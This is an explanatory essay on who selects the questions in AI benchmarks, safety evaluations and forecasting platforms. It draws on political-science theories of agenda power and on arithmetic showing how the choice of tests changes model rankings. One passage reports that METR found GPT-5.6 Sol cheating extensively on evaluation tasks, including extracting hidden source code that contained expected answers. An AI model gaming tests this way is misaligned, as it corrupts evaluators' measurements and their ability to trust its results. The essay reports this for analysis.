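# Who Decides Which Questions AI Evaluations and Forecasting Platforms Ask

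## How a question gets into an AI test or a forecasting platform

Much of what people know about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from benchmarks, which compare what AI models can do; safety evaluations, which test for ways a model could cause harm; and forecasting platforms, which collect predictions about what will happen. These cover only the questions that someone chose to include. Companies, governments, funders, researchers and platform editors choose most of them, usually long before anyone tests a model or makes a forecast.

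Which risks, abilities and outcomes does nobody test or forecast, and does anyone's power explain the gaps? Political scientists use the term "agenda power" for the ability to decide which questions come up, as distinct from deciding the answers. But a question can also be missing because it costs too much to ask, because nobody knows how to pose it or, in a few cases, because it is dangerous to ask in public.

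### The three instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A typical example, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with short answers, and an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for a broader phenomenon. For GSM8K, that phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Someone chose school word problems to represent it and could have chosen other tasks.

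A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to. Some evaluations use a fixed set of tasks, as a benchmark does. Others use red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and adapt their methods to the model. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It gave the model a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. One aim was to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. The model cheated a great deal, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number,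 so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

A forecasting question asks people how likely a future event is. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved as No. Every such question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for how and when the platform will judge it true or false. This requirement changes what people can ask. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. An administrator can settle the second question quickly, but it is no longer about collapse.

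For tests of models, it also matters who does the testing. First-party evaluation is testing by the model's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the tests that the company ran before release, so it is first-party. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is third-party, although METR needed access from OpenAI to write it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes the usual complaint about first-party testing from a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

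### Six stages, and where questions drop out

A question passes through roughly six stages before its answer reaches the public. These are the people who usually decide at each:

| Stage | Benchmark | Safety evaluation | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding the work | Companies, universities, government labs | Developers, governments, philanthropists | The platform, or a partner that sponsors a tournament |
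| Naming the topics | The researchers who build it | Developers, through their safety frameworks; government institutes | Platform staff and tournament partners |
| Writing the questions | The same researchers, or the authors of older exams and benchmarks | The evaluators and outside experts | Platform staff and users |
| Filtering the questions | The researchers | The evaluators | Moderators |
| Deciding which tests to run | Developers and independent testers | Developers' internal teams; third parties, within the access they have | Forecasters, who pick what to answer |
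| Publishing the results | Developers and independent testers | Developers; third parties, sometimes with the developer's approval | The platform |

**Funding.** A question that lacks a sponsor never reaches a writer, so nobody has to reject it. Developers pay for the tests they run on their own models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for outside testing as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Governments have also built testing bodies, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) now has ten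 members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. On Metaculus, tournaments with cash prizes are often joint projects with a nonprofit or a government agency that wants forecasts for its own decisions.

Aspen Digital, a policy programme, says that benchmark creation has historically been driven more by the goals of AI researchers than by targets set by experts in other fields or by the public. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 18.5% covered reasoning, 8.1% covered alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) and 5.7% covered code generation.

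Safety evaluations take their topics largely from frontier AI safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out how they will identify and handle serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that most frameworks concentrate on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Researchers can still test for a harm that a developer's framework omits, but the framework then doesn't tie any safeguard to the result. The forecasting platform Metaculus accepts questions on almost any topic but gives priority to a few areas, including AI, health, geopolitics and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do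 the most good.

Benchmark authors often reuse existing questions. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of benchmarks included items the authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% included items generated by a language model (many benchmarks mixed these sources). Reused questions carry over the choices of whoever first wrote them. For example, students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME questions therefore shows little about how well a model handles large numbers. Crowdsourced benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam draw on a wider group of writers.

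Writers of safety evaluations face a different obstacle. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing whether a model can help make a weapon may require prompting it to do part of the work, and some of that work is too dangerous to attempt.

Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a forecasting question, but making it precise is hard. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test devised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event will happen. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass, because nobody has defined what would count as such a goal. Metaculus advises breaking a theme like this into several specific, testable questions, which cover only the parts that somebody knows how to measure.

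Metaculus is unusually open about how it filters questions. Community-elected volunteer moderators review what users submit. Under its guidelines, they should reject any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. They should also reject questions that interest almost nobody, would spread hazardous information or, in most cases, could give someone a reason to commit a harmful act. Metaculus acknowledges that many submissions are interesting and well written, but it tries to approve only as many as its forecasters can properly attend to.

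Benchmark authors rarely have a written filter of this kind. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items solely from readily accessible datasets, and only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of possible tasks. For most benchmarks, it is therefore hard to say what the authors passed over, or why. A safety evaluator may also lose questions after the model has answered them. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

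The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the job of developers' internal teams, whose work third parties can complement. Third parties have to ration their effort. According to the UK AISI's summary, the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to consider first how relevant a test is to a decision. METR made such a choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, focusing more on what the model could do than on how it was inclined to behave, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

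Access to models also limits which questions get asked, because outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The three produced without any company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

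Making forecasts on a forecasting platform is the closest equivalent to running an AI test. Metaculus sorts its questions by activity, so new comments and predictions move a question up the page. A question that attracts neither stays open but remains low on the list, with few forecasts.

Developers do not always publish the results of tests they have run. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did, but only developers can speak with authority about matters such as the cost of training or the labour of content moderators. Developers said in interviews that they give such disclosures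 low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic's 150 pages on Claude Opus 4.5 did the same in several places.

Third parties that evaluate AI models may not be free to publish their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None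 of the four could veto the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw without public notice. METR also says that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment, and that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls.

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to keep information secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that they should be as transparent as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

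Forecasting platforms show their forecasts as they come in, so the risk there is in how they resolve questions. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They mark it ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Nobody receives a score in either case.

### What depends on the results

Highly consequential decisions by companies and governments about releasing models "partially rely" on benchmarks and evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers often tie these decisions to test results through if-then commitments. For example, a developer promises to add security measures, restrictions on use and monitoring if a test shows that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that kind of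 help. Such a commitment works only for dangers that somebody tests for, and Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. Testing can also lead to repairs. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that work with the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements to the company's systems.

The law now requires some of this testing. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable and far-reaching ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols and to conduct adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should do this especially before first putting a model on the market, and the testing may be internal or external. Reuel and colleagues note that benchmarks also help determine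 which models fall under these duties. In California, Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which third parties took part.

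Researchers pay attention to scores too. Bean and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which improvements to a model count as useful, and so steer later work. Aspen Digital traces AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, to a benchmark that medical researchers created for that problem. Popular benchmarks also influence which projects get funded and which papers get published.

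Journalists report on the better-known measures. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to an *MIT Technology Review* article about what METR's time horizon measures and how people misunderstand it. The connection with investment is less direct. Companies use benchmark results in their marketing, and customers commonly choose a model from published results without running their own tests, so a good score can bring in business whether or not it measures what the buyer needs.

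Forecasts reach decision-makers more directly, since the organisations that sponsor Metaculus tournaments usually want the answers for their own use. Governments also read forecasts. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, includes predictions about AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

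## What agenda power is and how to detect it

A moderator who rejects a forecasting question has affected what the platform asks. It is much harder to tell whether anyone exercised power over a question that nobody proposed. Political scientists debated this problem from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s. Their examples were city governments, but their arguments apply to any organization that chooses which issues to consider.

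To compare the theories, suppose a company sells a chatbot as a companion, and before each release a committee of seven employees chooses which risks to test for. The tests have never covered the risk that users become so attached to the chatbot that they withdraw from other people. This gap could have arisen in several quite different ways.

### Counting who wins

In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter argued that small elites ran the United States and its cities. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained that neither had tested the claim against actual decisions. He proposed a test, which Lukes (2005) describes in *Power*. A researcher must identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions in which the group wanted something that other groups opposed, and show that it regularly got its way.

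In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, in this way. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. They were largely different people in each area, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city, a position known as pluralism. Wolfinger (1971) adds in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that only 24 people were among both New Haven's 231 leading social figures and its 238 leading economic figures.

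Suppose a researcher on the chatbot company's committee proposed a test for unhealthy attachment, the head of product argued against it, and the committee voted it down five to two. The minutes would record the conflict and who won. Thirty sets of minutes would show whether the head of product usually wins, and anyone could check the result by recounting.

But this method counts only the proposals that somebody made. Lukes points out that Dahl judged New Haven's politics open to any dissatisfied group after studying groups that had got in but none that had tried and failed. Dahl knew about this problem, but the method still leaves out proposals that nobody made. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl had discussed control of the agenda as early as 1953, and that the best-known critics of *Who Governs?* attacked only one of its six measures of influence.

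### Keeping an issue from coming up

In *The Semi-Sovereign People*, published a year before *Who Governs?*, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that any organisation's rules and habits let some conflicts in and keep others out. Metaculus' preference for questions that an administrator can settle quickly has this effect, even if every moderator would find the excluded questions more interesting. The philosopher Iris Marion Young described a closely related idea, structural injustice, in which people who follow accepted rules together produce a harm that none of them intended.

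Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz built a theory of power on Schattschneider's phrase. According to Baldwin, their article "Two Faces of Power" (1962) became the most cited article that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. They argued that Dahl had looked only at the ability to win decisions, and that people also exercise power when they confine decisions to issues that are safe for them. Stone (2006) describes their position as a third way, distinct from both the elitist view of Mills and Hunter and Dahl's pluralism.

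In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) say that nondecision-making occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the means of force stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. A decision to do nothing is different, because the issue must already have come up. Their example is a small town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals and that the town traditionally settled everything unanimously, so they kept their complaints to themselves and nobody had to reject them.

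The administrators were guessing how others would respond. People adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz use the rule to warn against measuring power by counting wins. If a president sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass, all of them may become law, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

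Something similar could happen at the chatbot company. The company earns more when users talk for longer, and two years ago the head of product refused to fund a study of how late at night people use the chatbot. Because of that refusal, the researchers have since proposed only tests that they expect the committee to approve, and it has approved every one. Dahl's method counts whose proposals succeed, so it would make the researchers look like the most powerful people in the company.

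Their silence could also have an innocent cause. Bachrach and Baratz describe a man in uniform who halts when an armed sentry threatens to shoot. If he halts because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power over him. If he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he is responding to authority, and the gun is irrelevant. Likewise, the researchers might have found the head of product's reasons for refusing the earlier study sound. An outsider would see the same empty agenda whether the researchers were persuaded or afraid.

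In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. As Lukes quotes them, a nondecision can stop a demand before anyone voices it, before it reaches the people who decide, or after they have agreed to it, while someone else is carrying it out. For example, the chatbot company's committee could approve a test for attachment, but the company could then assign nobody to run it.

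### Shaping what people want

Lukes, who first published his theory in 1974, argued that the most effective use of power may be to keep people from forming a grievance at all, by influencing what they know, believe and want. People may then be unable to imagine an alternative, or may regard the present arrangement as natural or even good for them. Lukes therefore rejected Bachrach and Baratz's view that a researcher who can find no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are.

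Now suppose that nobody at the chatbot company has ever thought of attachment as a risk. New employees learn in their first week that long conversations mean satisfied customers, and the company tells users the same thing in its advertising. The researchers have nothing to propose, so they don't fear a refusal, and the users don't complain.

Lukes also thought that Bachrach and Baratz paid too much attention to individual decisions. Institutions can exercise power through habit and inaction, and the people who benefit may not know that they are doing it. For Lukes, a drug company that doesn't know its drug is dangerous still exercises power over its customers if it could have found out. But cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. By this standard, the chatbot company's ignorance matters less than whether it could have learned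 about attachment when it chose its tests.

Claims about unformed wishes are hard to support. Lukes asks for some reason to think that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and for an account of how the powerful party prevented it. For the first, he suggests watching what people do when control loosens or a way out appears. He cites the reactions of Czechs in 1968, when the state relaxed its control, and the mass conversions of India's Untouchables to religions that proclaimed equality. It would be similar evidence if former employees of the chatbot company began testing for attachment as soon as they worked elsewhere.

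In the 2005 edition, Lukes admitted that he had wrongly treated each person as having a unified set of interests. A lonely user, for example, may want to talk to the chatbot and also want more friends. Lukes would let the user say what their real interests are, provided they can choose independently of the company's power.

### The objection that there is nothing to observe

Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's method, pointed out in 1963 that for every event, infinitely many others could have taken place, so a researcher who studies things that did not happen must choose among them. Lukes quotes Polsby as willing to count outcomes that many residents wanted and did not get, but Polsby refused to count those that only an outside observer considered important.

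The objection is serious when applied to AI tests. Any critic can name a risk that an evaluation leaves out and blame the developer's power, and no possible finding would clear the developer. If the developer's staff protested, the critic can say that they lost. If they kept quiet, the critic can say that they were afraid, and if they saw no problem, that the company had shaped their thinking.

Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, pressed this point by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory must be open to disproof. In Merelman's view, Bachrach and Baratz were trying to revive the elitist theory after Dahl's evidence had discredited it. He also noted that Springdale's elite could not stay unanimous. Wolfinger added that when supporters of a measure there had gathered enough backing through a local club, the village board gave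 way because the board feared a rival list of candidates. Officials anticipate reactions too, so the rule can work in favour of outsiders.

Wolfinger's most damaging criticism concerns the 1970 definition, under which every win by a decision-maker seems to count as a nondecision. In their study of Baltimore, he notes, Bachrach and Baratz counted conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that it helped to keep moderate and militant black residents apart. A label that fits all of these cases cannot help anyone tell where power was exercised. Wolfinger concluded that the necessary data were hard or impossible to gather, and that even the obtainable data would not show who held power. When people don't protest, although a theory predicts that they would if left alone, he saw no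 way to tell whether somebody's power had silenced them or the theory was wrong.

Debnam (1975) raises a narrower objection in *Nondecisions and Power*, and it is more useful for studying AI tests. Debnam argues that the concept fails to distinguish covert control, which somebody exercises, from the mobilization of bias, which may operate without anyone's direction and can even hurt the people in charge. Debnam adds that an ordinary study of decisions can find covert control. For example, a head of product who quietly cuts a budget and a marking rule that admits only short answers both keep questions out, but an investigator would look for them in different places.

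### What can be observed after all

Bachrach and Baratz had already answered part of this. They granted that a nondecision is invisible but argued that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules that block it. The sociologists in Springdale had found the school administrators' complaints, the tradition of unanimous votes and the reasons for keeping quiet, even though there was no public dispute.

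*Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz's 1975 reply to Debnam, argues that in a fairly stable society, the people who exercise most power are those who shape its norms, precedents and procedures, rather than those who make decisions or even those who draw up agendas. Studies of decisions take these things as given, so they can't show who benefits from having set them up. Bachrach and Baratz also accused Debnam of contradiction for treating nondecisions as both discoverable by ordinary methods and impossible to observe. But, citing Lukes and the political scientist Matthew Crenson, they said they suspected that their own conception of "interest" was too narrow to explain cases in which nobody seems to dissent. Their reply gives good grounds for studying procedures, but it doesn't address Wolfinger's complaint that the definition covers too much.

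Crenson did more to meet the objection, because he found a way to study why an issue is not raised. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail, he tried to explain why many American cities had been so slow to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that differences in pollution levels and populations could not fully explain the delay. He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equal pollution. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962.

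US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that although US Steel seldom intervened, its reputation for power was enough to keep pollution from coming up as an issue for years, and later to influence the content of the law. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would "just nod sympathetically" and agree that pollution was terrible, without ever taking a side. The campaigner thought an open fight might have achieved something.

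Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so comparing the two cities can't by itself show that US Steel was the cause. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, but in cities where industry had that reputation, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up. Gary's party should therefore have helped, so US Steel is the likelier obstacle. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air, so one issue can crowd out another.

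Lukes considers the study a success by his own two standards, because East Chicago's example gives reason to think that Gary's residents would have acted sooner under other conditions, and US Steel's reputation explains what held them back. His argument is weakest on jobs. He assumes that steelworkers would not have lost their jobs if the air had been cleaner, and Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Workers who feared for their jobs might have put up with the smoke as the better of two bad options. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought that the larger comparison reduced the 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". Although Crenson did not prove that US Steel kept Gary's air dirty, he showed that researchers can collect evidence about an issue that never came up and use it to test an explanation. His own explanation would have failed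 if pollution had come up just as often in cities with powerful industries.

### Telling power from other reasons

An omission alone is therefore not evidence of agenda power. Someone must have wanted the question asked, or been likely to ask it, and a person or rule must have prevented it. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether this happened.

The most direct evidence of agenda power is a refused proposal. It shows that somebody wanted the question asked, and often who rejected it. The reason for the refusal still matters, because Metaculus moderators reject well-written questions simply to avoid overloading forecasters.

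A question that a body used to ask but dropped is also informative, because the body had evidently thought of it and found a way to ask it. But bodies also drop tests for ordinary reasons such as cheating, which left METR without some of its results on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Insiders' testimony is often the only way to learn about anticipated reactions, because they leave no refusal on record. Bachrach and Baratz themselves had little faith in such testimony. Wolfinger cites their warning in *Power and Poverty* that the people involved may be unaware of what happened, anxious to hide it or preoccupied with their defeat. Testimony is more convincing when it embarrasses the person who gives it. METR, for example, admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its judgment calls. Interviews with developers can produce similar admissions.

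Finally, a researcher can check whether a comparable body asks the missing question. Wolfinger, despite his doubts, mentions another scholar's suggestion that comparison might identify things that failed to happen in a particular place. If one company doesn't test whether users become attached to its chatbot but another of the same size does, the test is possible and probably affordable. The comparison doesn't show who prevented the test at the first company, so it works best together with documents or testimony. It doesn't help when every company overlooks the same question, which is why the kind of power that most interested Lukes is also the hardest to find.

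A motive does not belong on this list. *Power and luck* (2012) quotes the political scientist Keith Dowding's argument that luck "enables some to get what they want without trying". The chatbot company gains from the missing test even if nobody there ever thought about it. Knowing who gains helps an investigator decide where to look first.

There are also four common explanations that do not involve power, and each of them can be checked:

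| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The body also leaves out other questions that cost as much | It pays for more expensive tests of less serious harms |
| No valid method | Researchers have tried to measure the risk and failed | Another body already measures it well |
| Ignorance | Nobody could have known of the risk when the body chose its questions | Published research or staff had already pointed to it |
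| Defensible priority | The body gave its reason beforehand and applies it to every question | The reason appeared only after criticism, or applies only to awkward questions |

Even when one of these explanations is true, someone's power may be part of the reason. A test may be unaffordable because the head of product sets the budget, and a method may not exist because nobody would pay to develop one. The investigator then has to ask the same questions about the budget or the research funding, and should stop when there is no more evidence to follow.

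Power and an innocent explanation can also both be present. Lukes considers cases in which two causes are each enough to produce the same result, so removing only one would not change it. The head of product might have been ready to block the attachment test in a year when the company had no money for it anyway. She would still have had agenda power, but taking away her veto would not have got the test done.

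## How the choice of questions changes the result

The chatbot company's committee can change which model comes first, or whether a panel calls a model dangerous, by choosing what to ask. It can do this even if every test it approves is fair, the models do their best, the scorers follow the rules, and the experts say exactly what they believe. The effect comes from simple arithmetic, so a committee that chose its questions at random could get the same reversals. A reversal alone is therefore no evidence that somebody chose the questions to produce it.

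### Rankings

Three models take the same four tests, each scored out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Privacy | Resistance to manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 73.75 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 72.5 |

A leads on mathematics and coding alone, with an average of 87.5. C leads on privacy and resistance to manipulation with 85, and A comes last with 42.5. B has the highest average across all four tests, although it doesn't have the top score on any of them. Of the 15 possible combinations of one or more tests, A wins outright in three, B in four and C in five, and the other three are ties.

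Even when all four tests are used, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. A leads if mathematics and coding together carry more than about 71% of the weight, and C leads if they carry less than about 45%. Repeating a test has the same effect as giving it more weight. If the benchmark's author adds a second privacy test and every model scores the same as it did on the first, C overtakes B by 76 to 74, although the second test adds no new information about either model.

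*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the ranking of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, using different selections of its eight tasks. The 70 ways of choosing four tasks produced six different winners. They also produced almost 60 different rankings of the top three, and almost 60 of the top five. Many of the models were variants of a single design, so some of these changes in ranking may reflect tiny differences in score.

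The same researchers also examined Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. Its overall winner, like model B, did not come first on any of the five tasks they list. When they dropped one task, a different model won in two of the four cases they show. They also found a version of the repetition problem in VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks. Two of the tasks use the same pictures of simple shapes, which gives that kind of picture extra weight.

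Changing the tests in a benchmark can reorder the leading models. One current example is the Intelligence Index, which an independent testing company uses to rank language models. Under version 3.0, Aigazine reported, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first place with 73 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. The company then changed the mix of tests. Under version 4.0, The Decoder reported, GPT-5.2 had 50 points, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49, and Gemini 3 Pro had dropped to third with 48.

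These gaps are small, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the distance between the top models is shrinking, so a modest change in the questions can more easily decide which model ranks first. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders and one of its tests in August, the rankings stayed largely the same and Claude Opus 5 kept first place. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, keeps scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index separate, because a difference between them may come from the tests as well as the models.

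Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current index, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Neither privacy nor resistance to manipulation is a category. Safety plays only a small part. For example, one evaluation, worth 5% of the total, gives no credit for a task if the model does something it was supposed to avoid. This is reasonable for an index of intelligence, but a buyer who reads it as a measure of overall quality is in effect looking at only the left half of the table above.

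Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks with more diverse tasks rank models less stably. They treated a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, from 0 (all tasks give the same ranking) to 1 (the rankings look random). They measured stability by how far the final ranking could move after a change that should be irrelevant.

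In seven benchmarks that average scores, some of a task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. If a share *a* of the correct answers is kept, a model that scored *s* on the task now scores *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *p*, where *p* is the expected score on random answers. Since *p* is the same for every model, the models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink and the task counts for less in the average. For example, randomising half of the mathematics and coding answers would put C ahead of B.

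Zhang and Hardt searched for the pattern of random answers that would disturb each ranking most. More diverse benchmarks were much easier to disturb, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. On SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13, they could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and they could reverse 54%. Even when every OpenLLM task kept at least half of its answers, one of the 100 models could move about 45 places. These are worst cases, and a typical change would disturb the rankings less. The experiment also varied only the weight of existing tasks, so it did not directly test the effect of adding tasks that a benchmark's designers never considered.

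A stable ranking isn't necessarily a better one, since a benchmark made of one task copied a hundred times would be perfectly stable. But models sometimes do rank similarly on different tasks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that the ranking of models on ImageNet, the main image benchmark of the 2010s, largely held on other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and the leading models of the period still came out in the same order, so whoever chose between the two benchmarks had little influence over the ranking. Hardt adds that this stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models.

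The ranking can depend on which models are included as well as on which tasks are chosen. Some benchmarks rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task, regardless of the margin. A, B and C tie under this rule because each wins half of its comparisons. Adding a weak model, D, that scores 50 on every task drops A to third place, because D beats A on privacy and resistance to manipulation but never beats B or C. Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks of this kind by adding weaker models to the top 20%. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

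An irrelevant model can change a ranking based on win rates, but win rates are harder than a plain average to rig by training a model on the benchmark's tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training for it to rank first. On the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the median was 22 under win rates and 13 under a plain average.

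A third rule is majority voting, in which one model beats another if most measures favour it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to accuracy, speed and brevity on a set of formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. With a circle like this, whoever sets the order of comparison picks the winner. Comparing GPT-4 with Qwen1.5 first, and then the winner with GPT-3.5, makes GPT-3.5 the overall winner, even though it is the least accurate of the three. The researchers searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such circles in 51 of 57 subjects.

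They also identified conditions that rule out circles. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be lined up so that, on every measure, scores fall with distance from the top model in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they examined. But a ranking without circles can still depend on the choice of measures. The scores of A, B and C are single-peaked, with B in the middle, and majority voting leaves all three tied. Adding a fifth task that ranks them as mathematics does would put A first, while adding one that ranks them as privacy does would put C first.

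### Expert judgment

Similar reversals occur when people vote on statements. Suppose a company will hold back a model only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards would also fail. It asks three experts:

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards would fail? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

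If the chair puts the first two questions to a vote and draws the conclusion from the results, the company holds the model back. But if the chair asks only the third question, the panel clears the model by two votes to one, even though every expert has answered honestly and consistently. This conflict is known as the discursive dilemma, and Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) explain that it is a general problem that cannot be solved simply by replacing majority voting with another method.

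Neither way of asking is obviously right. Voting on the two parts records the panel's reasons, and each part has majority support. But most of the experts think this model is safe enough to release, though for opposite reasons.

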